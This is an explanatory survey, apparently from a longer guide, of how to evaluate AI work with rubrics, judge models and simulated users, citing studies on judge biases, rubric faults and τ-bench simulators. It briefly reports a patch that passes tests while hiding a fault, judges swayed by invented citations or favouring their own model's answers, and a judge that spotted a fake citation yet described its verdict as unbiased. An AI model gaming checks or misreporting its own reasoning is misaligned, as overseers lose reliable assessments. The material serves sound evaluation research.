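The patch-similarity agent had 50 turns in this comparison because its fixes were too poor when it had 30. Preparing a rubric cost about 80 times as much as grading one patch with it. The cost per patch is therefore low when 16 patches share a rubric, but less attractive for a company that produces one deliverable per brief.

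The cost comparison omits a simpler method, a judge model that reads only the bug report and the patch, with no rubric. This judge succeeded 37.1% of the time, more often than either competing method. When the rubric writer couldn't see the code, the rubric method's success rate fell by 4.0 points to about 36.6%, so the rubric no longer helped. On patches from a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, the rate fell by only 1.4 points, and the rubrics still did better than the simple judge.

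Access to the code makes the criteria more specific. For one bug, the rubric written without access required a change to the code that handles relational operators. The one written with access specified the method to add and the class to put it in. The second is easier to check, but a correct fix might not use that method. Human-written fixes that passed all the tests averaged only 0.82 on these rubrics, often losing points for where they made the change.

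Strict criteria sometimes catch real faults that tests miss. One bug crashed the plotting library Matplotlib when a user saved a figure with an inset plot. A patch passed the tests and prevented the crash by returning an empty box, but the saved figure no longer placed the inset correctly. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size. Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5 review cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of these rubric failures as useful and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a shorter account of the work, suggests light human review to improve the criteria.

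### Turning criteria into code

Scores from a judge model may stop being comparable when someone replaces the model. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues turned their rubrics into programs. Experts revised a model's draft rubric, a coding agent wrote the checking program, and the experts inspected it. The experts and the program then scored the same outputs, and the team investigated every criterion on which the scores differed. Depending on the cause, they fixed the code, clarified the criterion, settled on one interpretation, or extended the program to accept another valid solution.

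Making requirements gradable loses some of their meaning. The team removed subjective requirements from the tasks if nobody could grade them reliably, and rewrote subjective criteria as properties that a program could check. For example, "the slides look consistent" might become "every title has the same font and size", but slides could meet that criterion and still look inconsistent.

A program can also misinterpret a criterion that seems simple. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that listed the well-known people, companies and other entities in tweets. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the # sign. GPT-4 wrote both of them a check that amounted to this:

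```python
def no_hashtags(output):
    return "#" not in output
```

The check worked for the second participant but not for the first. Grading more outputs didn't help, because the tool used the grades to choose among GPT-4's candidate programs, and all of them were based on the same misreading of the criterion. It would have been better to give GPT-4 the criterion with one output that should pass and one that should fail.

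### How rubrics go wrong

Faults in a rubric are hard to find just by reading it, and many are easier to see in the scores it produces. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) planted eight kinds of fault in 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify them. The model gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, and recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound.

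If a rubric is missing a criterion, two outputs can get the same score despite an important difference. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers. A rubric that checks only the column's name and values scores them equally, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone changes the data.

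Their system looks for such gaps by comparing attempts at a task, and then repairs the rubric. Its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the starting file. However, the system also had access to the differences between the correct answer and the starting file, and repairs based on a single attempt didn't change the grading. Attempts from three different models exposed further faults. Reviewing agents judged 11 of the 19 repairs based on these attempts to be improvements and four to be harmful. A repaired rubric could accept a mistake that all three models made.

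When criteria overlap, an output can lose points twice for the same fault. If the sample rubric had another five-point criterion, "separates the discount's effect from other causes", the recommendation would fail it for the same reason it fails the comparison criterion, and its score would drop from 50% to 35% (6 of 17 points). If outputs nearly always pass or fail two criteria together, the criteria may overlap, but they may also be separate requirements that good outputs tend to meet.

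A criterion that bundles several requirements can also distort the score. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined physician-written rubrics for medical conversations, in which some criteria gave full credit for "at least one of" several items and others required "all of" them. They split these criteria into separate items, divided the points among them, and graded the same answers again. On the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by about 19. The ranking of the six models did not change. Bundling may be deliberate, though, since a doctor might need to recommend only one of several suitable drugs.

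Badly chosen weights let an output fail an essential requirement and still score well. If the sample rubric gave five points for fitting on one page and one for the comparison, the same recommendation would score 83%. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria, but their "expert panel" was GPT-5.5 playing five personas, so a model rather than human experts judged which criteria were essential. Mutation testing can also reveal bad weights. If breaking only the most important part of a good output barely changes its score, that requirement needs more weight or should become a gate.

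Some criteria reward form over substance. For example, any figure would satisfy "States what the discount cost", so a better version would require the cost to match the company's accounts. A rubric writer can find such criteria by adding length, headings and confidently stated figures to a weak output, without improving its content, and checking whether its score rises. People can make the same mistake. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people grading chatbot answers, describes evaluators who valued length and apparent effort more than factual accuracy.

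### Graders who change their standards

Even a carefully written rubric may change once people start using it. Shankar and colleagues found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but also work out their criteria by grading, which they called "criteria drift". Five of their nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every entity in a list to be a proper noun, then decided that most would be enough. One participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

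The sessions were short, but the researchers doubt that the participants' standards would have settled with more time, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. Practice may not solve the problem either, since the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* became more familiar with their criteria over the first two rounds but not necessarily more accurate.

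A grader has drifted if it gives different verdicts on the same output at different times. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured drift by having people rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, with the same control idea in both. The researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for the control idea from their second-wave ratings of the AI ideas. Without this correction, more lenient grading could look like an improvement in the AI.

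It makes sense to grade a varied batch of outputs before settling the criteria for a new rubric. One participant in Shankar's study suggested grading at least 20. Anyone who changes a criterion later should regrade the earlier outputs. Otherwise the human labels will mix two standards, and some of the judge model's apparent errors will arise only because the human graders changed their minds.

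## Setting up a judge model

Once a rubric is ready, the company has to choose a judge model to apply it and decide what the judge sees, what kind of verdict it gives and how far it investigates. These choices affect the judge's error rate and cost.

### Grading one output or comparing two

A judge model can grade each output on its own, or compare two outputs and pick the better one. A company that wants to know whether a report is fit to send needs an individual grade, because the better of two reports may still be unacceptable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric grading and feedback for students as other tasks that need individual scores.

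When a judge model has to choose between outputs, direct comparison picks up differences that separate scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100, and two answers got the same score 67% of the time. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although one answer was better. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. The paper also cites evidence that direct comparison can strengthen a judge's biases on some tasks.

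*SCAN* (2025) notes that comparing every pair of systems gets expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Five systems need 10 comparisons per task, and 50 systems need 1,225. Comparing each system with one fixed baseline avoids this growth.

### Reference answers and grading scales

A reference answer is an example of good work that the judge is given with the output. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists a high-quality reference among the ways to make verdicts more reliable. A reference suits tasks with one right result, such as a sales total, but is riskier where good answers can differ, because the judge may mark down anything that departs from the example. In the Google experiment with bug fixes, the judge did better with a reviewed rubric than with the known fix alone.

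A reference doesn't remove bias either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that grade outputs combining images and text. Every judge favoured its own outputs with or without a reference, although the reference usually changed the size of the bias.

A pass-or-fail verdict suits a decision about a single output. A scale gives credit for partly correct work, which helps in ranking systems or tracking progress, but the company then has to choose a pass mark. According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), researchers have rarely tested the design of the scale on its own. One exception is *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which found that judge models' scores agreed most closely with people's on a scale from 0 to 5.

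If the company does use a scale, it should describe each level. The experts who graded proofs for Gonzalez and colleagues had six levels, including 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a proof with only small gaps in its explanation.

### One judge or several

Suppose the company with 10,000 monthly deliverables replaces its judge with a panel of three and accepts a deliverable when at least two of them accept it. Each judge still accepts 90% of the good deliverables and 30% of the bad ones. The benefit depends on whether the three judges make the same mistakes.

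| | One judge | Three judges, unrelated mistakes | Three judges, identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deliverables accepted (of 6,000) | 5,400 | 5,832 | 5,400 |
| Bad deliverables accepted (of 4,000) | 1,200 | 864 | 1,200 |
| Reported success rate | 66% | 67% | 66% |

If their mistakes are unrelated, the panel makes far fewer errors of both kinds. But the reported success rate moves slightly further from the true 60%, because false rejections fall by more than false acceptances. The panel helps the company decide whether to accept a single deliverable, but the company still has to correct the reported success rate.

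Real panels fall between the last two columns. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time, or 82% to 91% when neither called a tie. Some of that agreement may be shared error, which nobody can detect without human labels. Choosing judges from different companies should help but doesn't guarantee independence, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that work similarly to them. Adding judges can amplify some biases, according to research cited in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026).

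### Reading the work or investigating it

Most judges read what they are given and answer once. They can therefore miss problems that this material doesn't show, such as an agent's failure to save a file. Some newer judges are agents themselves, and open files or query databases before they decide.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of this kind for agents that operate computers and phones. After the agent finishes, the judge explores the device to find where the app keeps its data, and writes a rubric for the task. It then checks each requirement by taking screenshots, reading files or querying databases. A program combines the findings under fixed rules. On a live device, one confirmation from stored data is enough to show that a requirement is met, but it takes two separate checks to show that it isn't. The agent's own claim to have finished never counts as confirmation.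 If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge abstains.

In one test, an agent had to record one video but recorded three. A judge model given only the final screenshot passed the attempt, but VeriCUA found all three clips in the phone's storage and failed it.

| Test | Failed attempts passed by the screenshot judge | Failed attempts passed by VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided | VeriCUA's accuracy when it decided |
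|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop computer) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

These figures count an abstention as a rejection, which lowers VeriCUA's false acceptances. But on AndroidWorld VeriCUA also accepted more of the successful attempts than the screenshot judge did (87.9% compared with 69.7%), so it isn't simply stricter. Its true error rate on OSWorld may be lower than the table shows, because Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of its 28 false acceptances there were successful attempts that the benchmark wrongly marked as failures.

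VeriCUA costs about ten times as much as a judge that makes one call, so the team recommends it for filtering data and assigning rewards rather than for interactive use. On 1,019 recorded attempts with human labels, VeriCUA running on Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.2% of the time, while a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7%. The two were nearly level on the 284 hardest recordings (70.4% and 69.7%). If the judge has only a recording and can't gather further evidence, it may be better to pay for a stronger model than for a longer investigation.

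### How large the biases are

A biased judge favours some outputs for reasons unrelated to their quality. Early research on judge models focused on the order of the answers, their length, and whether the judge had written one of them. Order now affects judges much less, but formatting and citations turn out to affect them a great deal.

Between April and June 2025, Soumik measured several biases in five judge models, using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The score for each bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the other. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always chose the answer with the feature.

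| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for headings, lists and other markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the order of the answers hardly changed their verdicts. The preference for whichever answer came first was at most 0.04 in all five.

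*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 12.6% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. But a judge can change its verdict on two similar answers without favouring the first or the second overall. Lukassen and colleagues allowed for some of this inconsistency by sending each original prompt twice and subtracting the changes that occurred between the identical prompts.

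The order of the answers still affects some cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They cost about 37 times less than the 2026 language models and gave more consistent verdicts, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

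Judge models vary in how much they prefer longer answers, and the preference applies mainly to padding. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs.

On 30 of the pairs, four of the five judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it only 57% of the time, so easier reading may not fully justify the judges' preference. This was a small check, and one of the two people was Soumik. Formatting rarely makes a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. Yin and colleagues added equations, headings and labels to wrong answers to maths problems and left the right answers plain. Their three judges still chose the right answer 91% to 98% of the time.

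False citations mislead judge models more. When Yin and colleagues added invented studies and institutions to wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested judge models on pairs of answers with the same content, only one of which displayed its sources. GPT-5.5 preferred that answer in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Nearly all their other verdicts were ties. Answers with plain padding almost always lost, so the extra length didn't cause the preference.

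Judges also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, all eight judges favoured answers from their own model, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. Neither the quality of the answers nor their order explained the effect, and it appeared even when the judges weren't told which model had written each answer. The bias can extend to related models. In the study of image-and-text judges, nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models showed a preference for the related model.

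Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no bias in judges towards their own model's answers when grading maths proofs. They could control for the experts' scores, which is important because a judge may score its own model's answers higher simply because they are better. The subject may also make a difference. Choosing a judge from a different maker than the system under test is still sensible, as long as that judge is accurate enough.

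### Which remedies work

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik compared this with eight other strategies. The table shows how often four of these strategies matched the correct label. The first number in each cell is for 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the set of ordinary chat questions from the 2023 study of GPT-4 as a judge. The second is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. "Combined" means swapping the order, reasoning step by step and scoring against a rubric.

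| Judge | Plain prompt | Swapped order | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |
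| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |

Swapping the order of the answers helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar, probably because swapping creates ties. People called a tie in 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, but most of the judges did so in only 3% or 4%, so the added ties bring the judges closer to the human labels. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie there is a mistake. A company that needs a winner would do better to send the pairs that swapping turns into ties to a person than to record them as ties.

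Step-by-step reasoning never lowered agreement on either test, although most of its gains on MT-Bench were too small to confirm with 400 pairs. It also raised GPT-4o's score for preferring longer answers from −0.04 to +0.26. A rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by only about two points either way, but it used general criteria such as accuracy and clarity rather than criteria written for the task.

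Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy had the highest accuracy on MT-Bench and cost about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same strategy cost about $0.015 and was slightly less accurate. All five models are now old, so the costs and rankings are less useful than the results on how well the remedies worked.

Yin and colleagues tested two other remedies on more recent judges. The first was a warning in the prompt that described the bias. In the second, self-correction, the judge checked its verdict for signs of the bias and then decided again. Self-correction helped in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. On the length test, for example, it raised Gemma 4's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%.

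Warnings worked better than self-correction against false citations. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 78.8% to 90.6% with a warning, but only to 84.4% with self-correction. The model's reviews of its own verdicts typically identified the citation as fake but still described the verdict as unbiased.

The wrong answer always had the citations in this test, so any distrust of citations would raise the score. The result doesn't show whether a warned judge also starts to overlook real differences in evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. One answer was plain and gave complete support, while the other had citations but left out or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose it under five instructions, from the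 mildest to the strictest.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer just because it looks well sourced | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add substance | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Put correctness first, and use only relevant support or reasoning to break a tie | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
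| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

Nearly all the lost decisions became ties. The last instruction comes close to telling the judge to call a tie, so its low figures are expected. The fourth is a fairer test because it explicitly lets the judge reward better support, but Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 21%.

A mild warning stopped the judge models' bias toward answers with citations. In another 100 pairs, the answer without citations was only slightly more specific, and people mostly judged the two a tie. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the weaker answer with citations in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10%. The mildest warning reduced all three rates to zero, and it lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points on the pairs with a real difference.

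Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step method. One call strips out the citations and lists each answer's claims, reasoning and missing support, and a second call compares the lists. Using this method, the three judges chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time, at five to six times the cost of a single call. The first call already does part of the judging when it lists missing support, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the second call adds.

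For the report on the loyalty discount, a judge's instructions might look like this:

```text
Requirement: the report compares customers who got the discount
with customers who didn't.

1. Quote the passage or figure that bears on this requirement.
2. Explain whether it meets the requirement.
3. Answer "pass", "fail" or "cannot tell".

Do not give credit just because the report is long, neatly
formatted or full of citations.
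```

The company can send every "cannot tell" to a person.

### How closely a judge can match experts

OpenAI built a judge model for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional work. The test has tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of these tasks. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons, with tools for opening the files.

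The grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. Both figures give half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Picking winners by coin toss would score 50%, so the grader covered about three-quarters of the distance between guessing and the experts' level.

The average combines easy and hard cases. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's and usually loses. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a grader could do well on it by nearly always choosing the human. Agreement was lower for strong OpenAI models. Strong work is harder for everyone to judge. But the grader came closest to the experts' level on models from other companies, which suggests it also favours models from its own maker.

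The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably. The grader had no internet access and could run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks. It also lacked some fonts and handled sounds other than speech poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts as the main method.

Because the experts also disagree with each other, the 65.7% is an imperfect measure of the grader's accuracy. As a simplification, suppose every comparison has a right answer, nobody calls a tie, and all mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability *p*, their 70.8% agreement rate means *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.708, so *p* is about 0.82. Even a perfect grader would then agree with a single expert only about 82% of the time, and the expert's mistakes would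 be counted as the grader's. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's grader is right about 74% of the time.

The company can raise this ceiling by using the majority verdict of several experts. With three experts of this accuracy, a perfect grader would match the majority about 92% of the time. But adding experts won't help if they disagree because they want different things. It also won't help if they share a weakness with the grader, such as a taste for polished slides, because agreement then overstates how often the grader is right. Even with high agreement, the overall score can be wrong if the grader's mistakes mostly go one way.

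### Lenient grading of proofs

Judges of mathematical proofs often make such one-sided mistakes. Gonzalez and colleagues collected proofs for 272 problems from five AI models and counted a score of at least 0.9 as a pass. Three of their seven judges show the pattern. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
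|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because it failed more of the sound proofs, which offset many of the flawed ones it passed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best judge overall but still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. Stronger models have since come out and may be less lenient.

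Changing the instructions barely helped. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, and the correlation between its scores and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. Asking for a plain pass or fail left the judges just as lenient. Part of the problem may be presentation, since Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

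The errors also depended on the branch of mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 below the experts', probably because they penalised proofs for leaving out routine steps that a specialist would accept. A correction based only on combinatorics proofs could therefore make a judge's scores for complex analysis less accurate.

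## Using a simulator in place of users or the physical world

Judge models, rubrics and unit tests mostly grade finished work. But a customer-service agent or a robot works in steps, and each step depends on how the customer or the world responded to the last one. Recorded conversations don't include answers to new questions that an agent asks. A simulator generates responses as the agent or robot acts, so it can expose mistakes that occur only when a customer leaves something out or a cup slips.

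A verifier still has to check whether each attempt succeeded, so a simulated success rate can be wrong because the simulator's responses were unrealistic or because the check was faulty.

### One simulated conversation, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the AI agent being tested can't see. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. In one published conversation, GPT-4 plays a shop customer called Yusuf Rossi and the agent runs on GPT-4o.

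1. The hidden instructions tell the customer to exchange two items from a delivered order. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home.
2. The customer mentions "a couple of exchanges" and declines to give his email address. The agent finds his account from his name and zip code.
3. When the agent asks for details, the customer describes only the keyboard. The agent looks up the stock and offers two models, and he picks one.
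4. The agent submits an exchange for the keyboard alone. The order's status in the database changes from "delivered" to "exchange requested".
5. The customer now brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one and submits a second exchange, but the tool returns an error because the order no longer counts as delivered. The agent transfers the case to a person.
6. A program compares the final database with the expected one, which has a single exchange covering both items. They differ, so the agent scores 0.

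The shop's policy allowed one exchange per order and required the agent to collect all the items first, so the agent was at fault. But it might well have succeeded if the customer had described both items at the start.

For other tasks, the program also checks that the agent's messages contain certain facts, such as the amount of a refund. The program can still miss a breach of policy. If an agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it, the database still ends up in the right state and the agent passes.

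A single run is weak evidence of how reliably an agent completes a task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly altered version of the Rossi task five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer, and the agent succeeded four times. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all of eight attempts. Each conversation cost about $0.61, including $0.23 for the simulated customer.

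### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people. Three separate groups of participants played the customer in the same 165 shop and airline tasks. The team also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

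The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers, including those played by GPT-4o, were wordier and more cooperative than people.

| Share of the customer's messages that… | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
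| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach or suggest an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added without being asked that it didn't know the order number, and finished in three turns.

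Zhou and colleagues argue, plausibly, that this cooperative behaviour makes the agent's job too easy. But the models that behaved most like people didn't always give the most accurate success rates. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the models on the team's index of overall resemblance to people, with 76.0 out of 100, while one group of people measured against another scored 92.7. Success rates with DeepSeek-V3.1 differed from those with people by an average of 11.9 percentage points across five levels of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the index, but success rates with it were off by 8.1 points, the same as the difference between the groups of people.

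The human baseline also has weaknesses. Participants acted out problems that weren't their own, and the team kept only conversations in which a judge model rated them as following their instructions well enough. This filter may have removed some of the confusion that real customers cause.

The participants also disagreed with the automated check. Of the conversations it marked as failures, they considered 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither verdict is clearly right, because a customer may be happy with an exchange that breaks the shop's rules, the check doesn't measure how the service felt, and some τ-bench tasks have known faults. Simulated customers' ratings of the service can't replace people's because they are too high. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were inflated by 18% of the scale.

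To test how much the results depend on which model plays the customer, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 shop tasks with each of four customer models. The success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a change of simulator could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

They then picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They grouped participants by age and by dialect or country, with about 40 people in most groups, and each person did four tasks. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with the American participants.

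The simulated rate almost exactly matched the agent's success rate with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), but the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% compared with 33.4%). The gap between the dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, although the design can't separate dialect from every other difference between the groups. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

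The errors also varied with task difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans.

Part of the result for the hardest tasks may be an artefact of how the tasks were sorted. The team sorted them by their results in five simulated runs, then used those same results as the simulated success rates. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent would probably have done better on some of the "0%" tasks in any new test. Chance doesn't easily explain the shortfall on the 60% tasks, because the average for all the shop tasks was higher than 60%, so success rates on these tasks would tend to rise in a new test.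 But there were only three tasks at that level.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Human customers more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who sees only simulated failures may therefore not learn how badly the agent handles confused customers.

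### Making simulated users more realistic

Instructing a model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the average error in its success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

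Real conversations can give a simulator more information about the user it plays. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents, then rated them. GPT-4o turned each conversation into a profile of the user, including what they knew or wanted and how they wrote. A simulator then played that user with the same kind of assistant, and a judge model rated the result.

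| | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human ratings, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Rank correlation with the best kind of profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation when the judge rated the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Cost per conversation, simulated with a profile | $0.09 | $0.10 |
| Cost per conversation, human | $5.33 | $6.50 |

The third row helps separate the simulator's errors from the judge's. In maths tutoring, the judge's ratings were imperfect even on real conversations, and simulated students lowered the correlation only a little further. In document writing, the simulated users had a larger effect.

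These profiles came from the same conversations that supplied the human ratings, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works for new users. Dou and colleagues then used the method to rank 18 assistants, including several newer models the participants had never used.

A simulator built from real conversations might also fail with an unfamiliar assistant. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConvApparel* with assistants for clothes shopping. Their dataset, which Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe in an article of the same name, has more than 4,000 human conversations. The team sent some participants to a helpful assistant and others, without telling them, to one designed to misread requests and search badly.

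The team built three simulators: one from instructions alone, one given examples of similar human conversations, and one trained on the conversations directly. For the main test, the second and third had data only from conversations with the helpful assistant. When they talked to the bad assistant, both acted noticeably more frustrated and rejected more of its suggestions, as people had. The simulator built from instructions alone stayed polite and patient.

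Even with the better simulators, a program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones identified nearly all the simulated ones, partly because their grammar was flawless. Meshi and Goldman say it is still unknown how realistic a simulator must be to train a good assistant.

A user model trained on human data can still be unrealistic in a different setting. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people, probably because the models were bad at following the τ-bench instructions. Conversations from the company's own service are likely to be more useful than a general-purpose user model.

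### Correct rankings with wrong success rates

Zhou's and Seshadri's teams each tested only one agent with people, so their results show errors in the simulated success rate, but not whether comparing agents with simulated customers would favor the wrong one. The two errors can occur separately. For example, a simulator can overestimate every agent's success rate and still rank the agents correctly.

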